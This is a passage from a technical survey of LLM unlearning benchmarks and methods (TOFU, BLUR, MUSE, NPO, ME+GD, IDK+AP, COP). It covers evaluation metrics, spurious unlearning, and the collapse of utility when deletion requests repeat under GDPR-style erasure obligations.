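Semantic similarity compares the model's answers before and after unlearning. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. The score falls when the unlearned model adds new material to its answers. For example, when asked how many novels the invented author Yevgeny Grimkov had published, one unlearned model said five instead of nine and added a list of titles, but its answer still matched seven of the eight words in the correct answer.

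The entailment score is the most direct check on facts. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares each output with the true answer, and the score is the share of pairs in which it does follow. On TOFU, the direction depends on the purpose. For authors the model should remember, the output has to follow from the true answer, which penalises invented extras. For forgotten authors, the true answer has to follow from the output, which detects a leak even if the output also contains other things. (The judging model handled meaningless strings badly, so Yuan and colleagues automatically count an output as "not entailed" if its ROUGE score is below 0.1.)

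Forget efficacy combines five of the six measures on the forget set:

$$\text{FE} = 1 - \frac{R + P + T + C + E}{5},$$

where $R$ is ROUGE, $P$ answer probability, $C$ semantic similarity and $E$ entailment. $T$ is a rescaled truth ratio, $1 - \min(R_{\text{truth}}, 1/R_{\text{truth}})$, which is zero when the model has no preference and rises if it prefers either the true answer or the false ones. Token entropy is left out because it doesn't involve the true answer.

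Yuan and colleagues calculate model utility as the harmonic mean of eighteen numbers, using six measures on each of three sets of questions (the other invented authors, real authors and world facts), whereas TOFU uses nine numbers. Their utility of 0.74 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.62 from Ji and colleagues.

These are the forget-set results for three methods on the 10% task, with lower values better in every column except the last:

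| Method | ROUGE | Probability | Rescaled truth ratio | Similarity | Entailment | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME+GD | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| NPO+GD | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| IDK+AP | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Forget efficacy is an ordinary average, so it hides the fact that NPO+GD and IDK+AP reach nearly the same score for quite different reasons. IDK+AP, which is trained to refuse, almost never states the truth, but it still gives the tokens of the true answer an average probability of 0.70, so the facts are evidently still in the model. NPO+GD makes the original wording unlikely, but about a tenth of its answers still imply the truth. Someone who only reads the model's answers would therefore prefer IDK+AP, while someone worried about extraction would prefer NPO+GD.

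Forget efficacy also doesn't compare a method with a retain model, so a method can't be marked down for overshooting one. ME+GD has the best score partly because its ROUGE is a tenth of the retain model's. By TOFU's standard that is a departure from the target, but it is what Yuan and colleagues are aiming for. Not needing a retain model also lets them calculate forget efficacy for real people, for whom none exists.

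### Testing the metrics on models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on the 10% task, using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They first trained sixty models so that they would know which ones had learned the facts about the twenty authors. Thirty learned the facts from the original questions and answers, from paraphrases or from biographies. The other thirty did not learn them. Some of these trained only on the remaining authors, and others also trained on false answers about the twenty or on biographies of real celebrities. They also varied the learning rate and the length of training, so that a metric couldn't succeed by detecting an incidental feature of one training run.

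A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model that learned the facts than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so random scoring would have a faithfulness of 0.5.

Dorna and colleagues then took about 400 unlearned models, made with eight methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that the metric classed as having forgotten. They used two interventions to test whether the metric was right. The first was quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision (here four bits each) to save memory. Quantization adds no knowledge, so a metric scores lower if it shows more knowledge afterwards. The second was relearning, which trains the model for one more pass through the forget set. They gave a retain model the same extra training and compared the gains. If the retain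 model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the metric gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, because the faster recovery suggests that the unlearned model still had the knowledge.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
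| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (from the loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength, the best metric overall, depends on how much of the true answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If three tokens out of ten are enough, the score is 0.7. Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the earlier ones.

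No other metric was better than the truth ratio at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from those that hadn't. ROUGE, which most earlier papers used to judge a model's output, was much worse. But when the truth ratio indicated that a model had forgotten, relearning often restored the knowledge more than twice as fast as a retain model learned it. This test is demanding because all twelve metrics use only the model's current outputs and probabilities, and relearning changes both.

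The result doesn't carry over directly to forget quality, partly because the p-value from the KS test wasn't among the twelve metrics. Dorna and colleagues also changed the truth ratio to the probability of the true answer divided by the combined probability of the true and false ones, so that it measures how much the model knows. They replaced TOFU's test questions with paraphrases, because the model trained on the originals. They cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the input raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

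Even with good metrics, a method's ranking can depend on which ones are combined into the overall score. When Dorna and colleagues included membership inference, gradient ascent plus the ordinary retain loss came last of the eight methods, with a score of 0.009. When they combined only forgetting and utility, the same method came first with 0.87. It had suppressed the forgotten answers far below the retain model's level, which lowers the score that includes membership inference but raises the one that doesn't.

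### When the answer survives in other words

Li and colleagues' other example involves NPO. Asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in, the model should originally answer "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After unlearning, the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20 and the rescaled truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34, but the model still answered "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning.

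This example is weaker than it looks, because a model that had never heard of Hsiao Yun-Hwa might also guess English. Their systematic comparison is more convincing. They sampled a range of answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had a language model rate how close they were in meaning to the true answers. The NPO model's answers were almost as close as the most probable fifth of these samples, and considerably closer than those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. Guessing alone can't explain that gap, since the retrained model guesses too.

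Their explanation, which they call the squeezing effect, is that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model gives the original sentence a probability of 0.90, a paraphrase 0.05 and everything else together 0.05. If unlearning pushes the original down to 0.10 and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.45. The model now tends to avoid the original sentence but often states the same fact in other words. When Li and colleagues tracked these probabilities during training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised those of the most likely alternatives. Gradient ascent later destroyed these alternatives along with everything else, but under NPO their probabilities stayed high.

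TOFU's truth ratio uses a paraphrase to guard against this, but only one for each question, and the probability may have moved to a different paraphrase. To address this, Li and colleagues lower the probability of the model's own most confident answers along with that of the original. On a combined score for forgetting and utility, the stronger version of their method reached 0.61 on the 10% task with the smallest model, a modest gain over NPO's 0.58, while retraining scored 0.64. A language model acting as judge also rated the method's outputs as more natural and less similar to the original answers than those of the older methods.

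### Two questions in one prompt

Each question in these tests concerns either a forgotten author or a remembered one, never both. TOFU's questions nearly always give the author's full name, so an unlearning method could score well by making the model react to certain names. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue that features shared by many benchmarks can make progress look greater than it is. They add that they don't mean to discredit any one benchmark and that a fully comprehensive one would be extremely hard to build. Dorna and colleagues, who maintain TOFU, accept the criticism as a limitation of their work.

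BLUR, which shares several authors with that paper, turns one of its ideas into a larger test. Hu and colleagues took each of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set and put a question about a remembered author after it in the same prompt. A retain model should still be able to answer the second question. They then measured how much of the target model's answer to that question, by ROUGE-L recall, appeared in the unlearned model's output:

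| Method | Remembered author alone | After a question about a forgotten author |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GA+KL | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| NPO+KL | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 | 0.28 |

SCRUB is an older unlearning method that Hu and colleagues included for comparison. Apart from plain gradient ascent, the methods' scores fell by between 34% and 43%. Gradient ascent's score had little room to fall because, on the single questions, it was already below the 0.36 that an untrained Llama 2 gets from shared wording. The other methods' scores on the double questions are also near or below that level, so their answers may contain little of the remembered information.

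It is less clear how much of this drop is due to unlearning. Hu and colleagues report no ROUGE score for the target model on the double questions. That model learned from single questions with single answers, so it may well have trouble with two at once. Without that score, the drop is only an upper limit on the damage from unlearning.

In another of BLUR's tests, Hu and colleagues inserted terms from the forget set into the wrong options of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The TOFU models' accuracy rose from about 0.46 to 0.50 for all five methods, perhaps because unlearning had made those terms unlikely and so the wrong options easier to dismiss. On a different benchmark, about hazardous knowledge, the same change cut the accuracy of a method called RMU from 0.61 to 0.50. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget set, and a term from that set anywhere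 in the question can apparently trigger the disruption.

### How the model learned the facts

TOFU's target model learns each fact from a single question-answer pair, which it sees five times. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, investigated whether this affects how easily the fact can be removed. They taught the same facts to three sets of models. One set learned each fact from a single description, another from several paraphrases, and a third from longer passages that each contained many facts. They extended TOFU and a second data set, Eval-DU, which has 862 facts about the family ties, jobs and birthplaces of a hundred invented people.

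Training on paraphrases instead of single descriptions made a difference even before unlearning. On the Eval-DU facts, Llama 2 models trained on single descriptions gave the right answer a probability of 0.95 in the wording they had trained on, but only 0.47 in new wording. With paraphrases, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. On TOFU, the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.12 with single descriptions and from 0.99 to 0.16 with paraphrases. Much of what a TOFU model has learned is therefore tied to particular sentences. TOFU's figures for new wording are lower than Eval-DU's partly because they cover a whole answer, which can be phrased in many ways, whereas Eval-DU's cover only the missing name or detail.

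Wu and colleagues then applied gradient ascent and task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. They ran each method at increasing strength and compared how fast the models lost the target facts with how fast they lost other facts. Because some models started out knowing more, they measured each drop relative to the model's starting point.

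Facts were easier to unlearn when the model had learned them from paraphrases. For the same damage to its knowledge of other facts, the methods removed more of its memory of the original wording and more of its ability to answer in new wording. Longer passages made unlearning harder when they mixed facts to be forgotten with facts to be kept. Unlearning became easier again when the request covered whole passages, or when the two kinds of fact were in separate parts of a passage.

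These findings suggest that TOFU may make forgetting harder in one way and easier in another. Each fact appears in only one wording, which may make it harder to forget than a fact the model had met in several forms. But each fact also has its own question and answer, and each request removes an author completely, so nothing the model should keep is mixed in with what it should forget. Maini and colleagues deliberately left out requests to forget only one particular fact about a person. For example, a novelist might want a model to forget their home address but remember their novels, and both may well appear in the same biography.

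## TOFU as a series of deletion requests

Each of TOFU's three tasks is a single request, and the test ends once the method has handled it. Users of a deployed model would send requests at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on news articles and the Harry Potter books, gives the example of Alice, who asks a developer to delete her data, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. If the law allows 30 days for each request, the developer has to unlearn Alice's data before Bob's request arrives, and then unlearn Bob's from the resulting model.

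The law is a little looser than this, because the limit in the GDPR's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject* is a month, not thirty days. (If Alice writes on 1 March, her month ends on 1 April, the day Bob writes.) The developer can also extend the limit by two months where the complexity or number of requests makes it necessary, which would also make the two periods overlap. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?* adds that the developer must tell Alice about the extension, with reasons, within the first month. But *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* requires erasure "without undue delay", so saving some computation is probably not a good enough reason to keep Alice waiting for Bob.

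Waiting to process requests in batches would shorten the series but not eliminate it. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes a method for continual unlearning, assumes that developers collect requests and process them in periodic rounds, each covering one or more people. According to the EDPB, erasure is one of the GDPR rights that people use most often. A developer who ran one round a month would still alter the model twelve times a year.

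### A chain of models

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the target model, $F_1, \dots, F_T$ the forget sets in order of arrival, and $R_k$ the retain set available at request $k$. If $U$ is the unlearning procedure, the models form a chain:

$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, F_k, R_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, T.$$

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, add the condition that the developer no longer has the earlier forget sets at request $k$. This is realistic, since a developer who has promised to delete Alice's data shouldn't keep a copy. But if deleting Bob's data brings back some of what the model knew about Alice, the developer can't simply train on her data again to remove that knowledge.

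According to *ICCU*, a good procedure should produce a final model that behaves the same whatever the order of the deletion requests. New deletions should also not undo earlier ones or gradually weaken the model's general abilities.

After one deletion request, the standard of perfect forgetting is the retain model. After several, the choice is less obvious. One option is a model retrained without any of the deleted data. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) instead proposes comparing the unlearned model with the one the developer would have reached if the latest person's data had never been in the training set but all the earlier deletions had still happened. Any damage from those earlier deletions is then present in both models, so this comparison can't reveal it, though a comparison with a fully retrained model could. Yuan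 and colleagues' forget efficacy avoids the choice because it doesn't use a retain model.

### Three series from one data set

Yuan and colleagues made three series by repeating each of TOFU's standard tasks on new authors. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues later ran the same series with the same numbers of requests in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026).

| Each request | Number of requests | Authors removed in total | Retain set at first request | Retain set at last request |
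|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 10 | 20 (10%) | 3,960 questions | 3,600 questions |
| 5% (10 authors) | 10 | 100 (50%) | 3,800 questions | 2,000 questions |
| 10% (20 authors) | 9 | 180 (90%) | 3,600 questions | 400 questions |

The last series stops after nine requests because Yuan and colleagues need at least a tenth of the data for the retain term and for measuring utility. At each request, the retain set contains every author not yet marked for deletion. If Carmen Montenegro is in the third group, for example, the developer uses the answers about her to preserve the model during the first two requests, then has to make the model forget them in the third.

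Ten requests of 1% remove as many authors as the single 10% task and involve about the same amount of training. Yuan and colleagues make five passes through each forget set and process 32 examples per update, which comes to about six updates for the forty questions in a 1% request and about sixty for the four hundred in the 10% task. If a method copes with the 10% task but not with the ten small requests, the problem must be the repetition, not the amount it has to forget.

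### Which methods kept their utility

This table compares model utility after a single request of each size with the results of the ten 1% requests. Yuan and colleagues calculate utility as the harmonic mean of eighteen measurements, and the target model's utility is about 0.76.

| Method | One request of 1% | One request of 5% | One request of 10% | Ten requests of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.56 | fell to near zero |
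| GA+KL | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | fell to near zero |
| NPO+GD | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | fell to near zero |
| NPO+KL | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.44 | fell to near zero |
| DPO+GD | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | fell to near zero |
| DPO+KL | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | fell to near zero |
| IDK+GD | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.06 | avoided collapse |
| ME+GD | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | stayed high |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | stayed high |

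Most of the failures are unsurprising. DPO and GA+KL had already ruined the model with a single 5% request, so their results in the longer series show little about the effect of repetition. NPO's failure is more interesting because it could remove twenty authors at once and leave a usable model. When Yuan and colleagues used it to remove two authors at a time, utility fell to zero within a few requests.

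In the series with larger requests, ME+GD kept its utility throughout. IDK+AP did well at first but declined over the last few requests, and its utility was close to zero by the time 90% of the authors had been deleted. Yuan and colleagues found that forget efficacy was generally easier to maintain than utility. This makes sense, because a collapsed model produces little information about anyone.

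Zare Zade and colleagues report the average of utility and forget efficacy after each request. Gradient ascent fell to near zero immediately in all three series. NPO and refusal training started reasonably well in the 5% and 10% series and then deteriorated. In the 10% series, ME stayed at roughly 70 out of 100, DPO at about 45, and their own method close to 75. Their method trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier words, has been blurred.

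DPO's score may stay at about 45 only because the model refuses nearly everything from the first request on. On the single 10% task in the same paper, DPO+GD averaged 37, with a utility of 0 and a forget efficacy of 74.

The two papers also define forget efficacy differently. Zare Zade and colleagues include token entropy, so a model loses points for answering questions about forgotten authors with repetitive gibberish. On the single 10% task, ME+GD scores 0.46 by this measure and 0.95 by Yuan and colleagues'. Zare Zade and colleagues measure forgetting only on the latest forget set, so they wouldn't notice if knowledge of an author from the first request returned during the fourth.

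### Why NPO fails when requests repeat

NPO is gradient ascent with a brake, and the brake depends on a comparison with the reference model. Let $\rho = p_\theta(a \mid q)/p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)$ be the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference. The loss for one answer is

$$\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^\beta\right).$$

The reference doesn't change during training, so $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$. By the chain rule,

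$$\nabla \ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta\rho^{\beta-1}}{1+\rho^\beta}\,\nabla\rho = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a \mid q).$$

NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update by this fraction, a weight that is 1 at the start of training, when $\rho$ is 1. Suppose the answer's probability then falls by a factor of $e^{20}$, as happens if each token of a forty-token answer becomes about 40% less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, $\rho^\beta$ is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and the weight falls to 0.24.

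When Bob's request arrives, the reference becomes the model that has already unlearned Alice, because NPO normally uses the model at the start of a run as its reference. For each of Bob's answers, $\rho$ is therefore 1 again, and NPO returns to full strength.

This wouldn't matter if unlearning Alice had affected only what the model knows about Alice. But Bob was her neighbour in the data, and his answers have probably become less likely too. Suppose, for illustration, that each request lowers the probability of every remaining author's answers by a factor of $e^{10}$ as a side effect. The weight on a new forget set at the start of each request is then:

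| Request | Probability compared with the original model | Weight if the reference is the original model | Weight if the reference is the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | $e^{-20}$ | 0.24 | 1 |
| 4 | $e^{-30}$ | 0.09 | 1 |

If NPO keeps the original model as its reference, the side effects of earlier requests count as forgetting that has already happened, so each request starts more gently than the last. If the reference is reset to the current model before each request, the ratio no longer includes this damage, and NPO starts each request as plain gradient ascent. This happens once in the single 10% task and ten times in the series of 1% requests.

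The weight probably matters most for the balance between forgetting and retaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that AdamW, the optimiser both they and Yuan and colleagues use, adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, so scaling the whole loss has little effect on the size of the updates. But when the weight falls to 0.24, the retain term becomes about four times as strong relative to the forget term. Changing the reference removes that advantage. NPO+KL may have a further problem, because the KL term in Yuan and colleagues' formula also uses a reference model. If that reference changes too, the retain term keeps the model close to its damaged predecessor instead of the original.

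Yuan and colleagues tested their explanation by repeating the series of 1% requests with NPO's reference fixed to the original model. Utility then stayed stable through all ten requests, though lower than with ME+GD or IDK+AP. This is fairly direct evidence that the changing reference causes the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that NPO can forget this much data. They used it to remove 90% of TOFU's fictitious authors at once, with a forget quality above 0.05 and a model utility above 0.55 (on TOFU's nine measurements). To do so, they had to give the retain term twelve times the weight of the forget term. Yuan and colleagues didn't tune this balance for their series, so a heavier retain term might have delayed the collapse there too.

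Fixing the reference requires the developer to keep the original model, which retains everything it learned about Alice, Bob and everyone else who has asked for deletion. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a privacy risk and a violation of the basic requirements of the right to be forgotten.

In principle, the developer might not need the whole model, since NPO uses it only for the original probability of each answer. With TOFU, someone could record all 4,000 of these probabilities in advance and delete the model. But a developer doesn't know who will ask for deletion, or what questions and answers the forget set will contain, so they couldn't record the right probabilities for real requests.

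### ME+GD: the same target every time

ME+GD doesn't need a reference model for forgetting, because it always pushes predictions towards the same uniform distribution. Let $P_t$ be the prediction for token $t$ of a question and its answer, $n$ their combined number of tokens, and $\mathcal{U}_K$ the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. Then

$$L_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U}_K\big)\right], \qquad L_{\text{ME+GD}} = \alpha L_{\text{ME}} + L_{\text{GD}}.$$

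Each KL term equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of $P_t$, so minimising the loss maximises entropy, hence the name ME. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the forget loss is always between 0 and about 10.4. Once the predictions on the forget set are uniform, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Bob's request has the same uniform target as Alice's, so if her deletion has already made predictions about Bob less certain, the forget loss for his request starts lower.

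Yuan and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight on forgetting, to 0.1 for the single tasks and 1.0 for the series, reasoning that some requests may be harder than others. ME+GD kept its utility in the series despite this tenfold increase. The researchers also found that performance on the retain set was more stable when the forget loss included the question's tokens, which most other methods leave out.

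It is easy to tell that the resulting model has undergone unlearning. After the single 10% task, Yuan and colleagues asked it for the titles of Takashi Nakamura's books, and it repeated the same Cyrillic letter many times over. When they asked about a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, who was in the retain set, it correctly named Jordan Sinclair.

### IDK+AP and the shrinking retain set

Refusal training damages a model in a different way: it can make the model refuse questions it could still answer. After the single 10% task, the IDK+GD model still assigned an average token probability of 0.83 to the correct answers about remembered authors, but its ROUGE score on the same questions was only 0.14. The ordinary retain loss doesn't prevent this well, because it makes correct answers more likely without directly discouraging refusals.

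Answer preservation (AP) does both. For a question $q$ from the retain set, with answer $a$ and a refusal $r$ from the list, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_R,\; r\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(r \mid q)}{p_\theta(a \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

and IDK+AP minimises $L_{\text{IDK}} + L_{\text{AP}}$. The same steps as for NPO give the gradient for one question:

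$$W_{\text{AP}}\,\nabla\big(\log p_\theta(r \mid q) - \log p_\theta(a \mid q)\big), \qquad W_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(p_\theta(a \mid q)/p_\theta(r \mid q)\right)^{\beta}}.$$

Each update makes the refusal less likely and the answer more likely. The weight is 0.5 when the two are equally likely, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to 0.018 when the answer is $e^{40}$ times as likely as the refusal. The retain term therefore acts most strongly where the model is close to refusing a question that it should answer. On the single 10% task, the term raised ROUGE on the remembered authors from 0.14 to 0.71.

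In the series of 10% requests, IDK+AP's utility fell towards zero near the end because its scores dropped on questions about real authors and general facts about the world. Utility is a harmonic mean, so very low scores on these questions are enough to bring it down. ROUGE and entailment scores on the retain set stayed stable, so the fall was not caused by the model refusing questions about the remaining invented authors.

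Yuan and colleagues suspect that the retain set had become too small. With so few questions, the model can easily learn to make every answer far more likely than a refusal. The weight $W_{\text{AP}}$ then becomes tiny and the retain term has almost no effect, while refusal training continues on another 400 questions. The model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, because the weight would rise again if it began to refuse them. But no term in the loss penalizes the model for refusing questions about the capital of France.

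The retain set shrinks with each deletion request, so training repeats its examples more often. If training uses as many retain-set examples as forget-set examples, as in the original TOFU experiments, five passes through 400 forget-set questions require 2,000 retain-set examples. At the first request, these come from a pool of 3,600 questions, many of which the model sees once or not at all. At the ninth request, the pool contains only 400, and the model sees each one about five times. These 400 questions were also in the retain set for all eight earlier requests.

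To fix this, Yuan and colleagues added random examples from Alpaca, an unrelated data set of general instructions and responses. Once half the authors were gone, they added enough to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples. By the ninth request, four-fifths of the retain set came from Alpaca. With these additions, utility declined much less over the last few requests.

The repair works, but it doesn't prove that the vanishing weight was the cause. Adding Alpaca made the retain set larger but also much more varied, and the variety alone may have protected the model's general knowledge. Adding 1,600 questions about further invented authors would have helped separate the two explanations. A small retain set isn't enough on its own to cause the problem, since ME+GD kept its utility with the same 400 questions. The problem seems to come from combining a narrow retain set with training that teaches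 the model to refuse.

TOFU also exaggerates the shortage. It has 200 authors, so removing 180 leaves only 20. A developer who deleted 180 people from a large data set would still have almost all of it. Even without the original training data, they could easily find general text like Alpaca.

### Five requests with a fixed retain set

Belieni and colleagues ran a shorter series without this shortage. They split TOFU's 5% task into five requests of two authors each and used the other 3,800 questions as the retain set throughout. They tested Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters and tuned each method separately. On TOFU's nine-part utility measure, the two models started at 0.60 and 0.67.

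| Method | 1B model: after request 1 | After request 5 | 3B model: after request 1 | After request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| SimNPO | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Refusal training | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Every method lost utility between the first request and the fifth, so damage can build up even when the retain set doesn't shrink. It can also build up without a changing reference model, because SimNPO doesn't use a reference model at all.

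This ranking of the methods is almost the reverse of Yuan and colleagues'. In Belieni and colleagues' experiments, refusal training collapsed first, with a utility of 0.04 or less after three requests, while NPO declined slowly. In Yuan and colleagues' series, the refusal method IDK+GD was the only older method that withstood ten requests of the same size. The models and training settings differ, and Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, so neither result is enough to conclude that NPO is generally better or worse than refusal training when requests repeat.

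Unlike Zare Zade and colleagues, Belieni and colleagues measured forgetting on all the authors deleted so far, so they could check whether earlier deletions lasted. They did last over five requests. For NPO on the smaller model, extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest) was 0.09 after the first request and 0.08 after the fifth, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 in the original model.

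They also propose Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), a way to stop later requests from interfering with earlier ones. A linear layer in the network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $M$. Suppose that questions about Alice produce certain inputs to this layer. If a later update $\Delta M$ satisfies $\Delta M x = 0$ for each of those inputs, the layer's outputs for them stay the same, and the update doesn't change how well the model has forgotten Alice.

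After each request, COP therefore stores the main directions of the inputs that the forget set produces, as the columns of a matrix $V$. At the next request it replaces the gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^\top),$$

which removes the part of the update that acts on the stored directions. The retain term's gradient goes through the same filter, so training on the retain set shouldn't bring Alice's answers back either. COP stores neither her data nor the original model.

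COP makes a difference only from the second request on, because there is nothing to protect at the first. After five requests with COP, gradient ascent had a utility of 0.46 on the smaller model and 0.57 on the larger one, and refusal training had 0.47 and 0.48. NPO gained less from COP, rising from 0.50 to 0.53 on the smaller model and from 0.46 to 0.57 on the larger one. Forgetting was somewhat weaker with COP in several cases. For example, NPO's ROUGE score on the deleted authors was 0.33 with COP and 0.21 without it on the larger model.

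The protection is only approximate, because COP keeps at most 256 directions per layer for each request and the optimiser can slightly alter an update after the projection. The stored directions also accumulate, which leaves fewer available for later updates. In the smaller model, most layers take inputs with 2,048 dimensions, so eight requests that each used the full 256 directions would leave those layers unable to change.

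## Longer series of requests: MUSE, PCH and ICU-Bench

The TOFU series contain at most ten requests, all concerning short answers about invented authors. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) expect in *Forgetting-MarI* that a deployed model may receive hundreds or thousands of requests, and many of those will concern longer and messier text than TOFU's. MUSE tests methods on large batches of real text, but only four batches in a row. PCH and ICU-Bench use invented material, as TOFU does, but their series run to 300 and 100 requests.

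### MUSE: real text that the tester taught

Lee and colleagues built MUSE from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The text is real, but they know when the models learned it because they fine-tuned the models on it themselves. The articles date from after August 2023, and Llama 2 came out before then, so its pretraining data can't include them. For the books, they chose a model whose pretraining data don't contain Harry Potter. They fine-tuned each model on a forget set and a retain set together, and trained a retain model on the retain set alone. MUSE therefore allows the same clean comparison as TOFU, but with real text instead of invented facts.

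Real text makes it harder to say what the model should forget. *Forgetting-MarI* describes two newspaper articles about the same event, only one of which the developer has permission to use. The model should forget the other article's phrasing, but the permitted article also reports the event. A retain model settles this automatically, since it learns whatever the remaining articles contain.

MUSE has six criteria:

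- verbatim memorisation: the tester gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the real one, using ROUGE;
- knowledge memorisation: ROUGE on questions about the forget set;
- privacy leakage: a membership inference test on the forget set;
- utility: ROUGE on questions about the retain set;
- scalability: how results change as the forget set grows;
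- sustainability: how results change as requests repeat.

The privacy score uses a quantity called the AUC. Here it is roughly the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less likely to the model than a random passage that was never in the training data. With $U$ for the unlearned model and $R$ for the retain model,

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_U - \text{AUC}_R}{\text{AUC}_R}.$$

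On the news articles, the retain model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance. The target model's AUC is almost 0, and its privacy score is −99.8%, because it nearly always gives the passages it trained on a higher probability than unseen ones. Gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss (GA+GD) errs in the opposite direction, making the forgotten passages so abnormally unlikely that they are easy to identify. Its score is 108%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98.

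Plain gradient ascent scored 5.2% on the same articles, close to the ideal of zero, and removed all verbatim and knowledge memorisation. These three results would satisfy someone who had asked for deletion, but the model's utility also fell to zero in the first pass. Lee and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass in which utility fell below the retain model's, so gradient ascent ran for only one pass.

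For its sequential test, MUSE extends the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens, splits it into four batches of about 0.8 million, and removes them one after another. Each batch has more than five times as many tokens as TOFU, by the paper's count. MUSE tests gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either retain term. Utility tended to fall markedly as requests accumulated.

Repetition may not be the only reason for this. Lee and colleagues also ran single requests of increasing size, up to the full 3.3 million tokens, and utility was lowest at the largest size. Four batches in a row involve both more requests and more text, so either could contribute to the decline. The two methods without a retain term add little evidence either way, because both had zero utility after a single request of 0.8 million tokens.

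### A larger retain set

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, repeated the test using OpenWebText for the retain term instead of MUSE's retained news articles. OpenWebText is a large collection of web pages of the kind developers use for pretraining. Each update draws a fresh sample, so the model rarely sees the same passage twice. A developer could also reuse the collection for every request, whatever its topic.

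Klochkov's own method has two further parts. The "mean teacher" is a reference model that slowly follows the model in training. After each update it moves at most half a percent of the way towards the current parameters. The retain term keeps the model close to this moving reference, which permits steady progress but discourages sudden jumps. The forget loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is

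$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

times that of gradient ascent. The factor is 99 for a token with probability 0.99 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.01, so the loss acts strongly on memorised text and almost stops once the text is gone. Since the factor depends only on the current probability, it doesn't return to full strength with each request, as NPO's does when the reference model changes.

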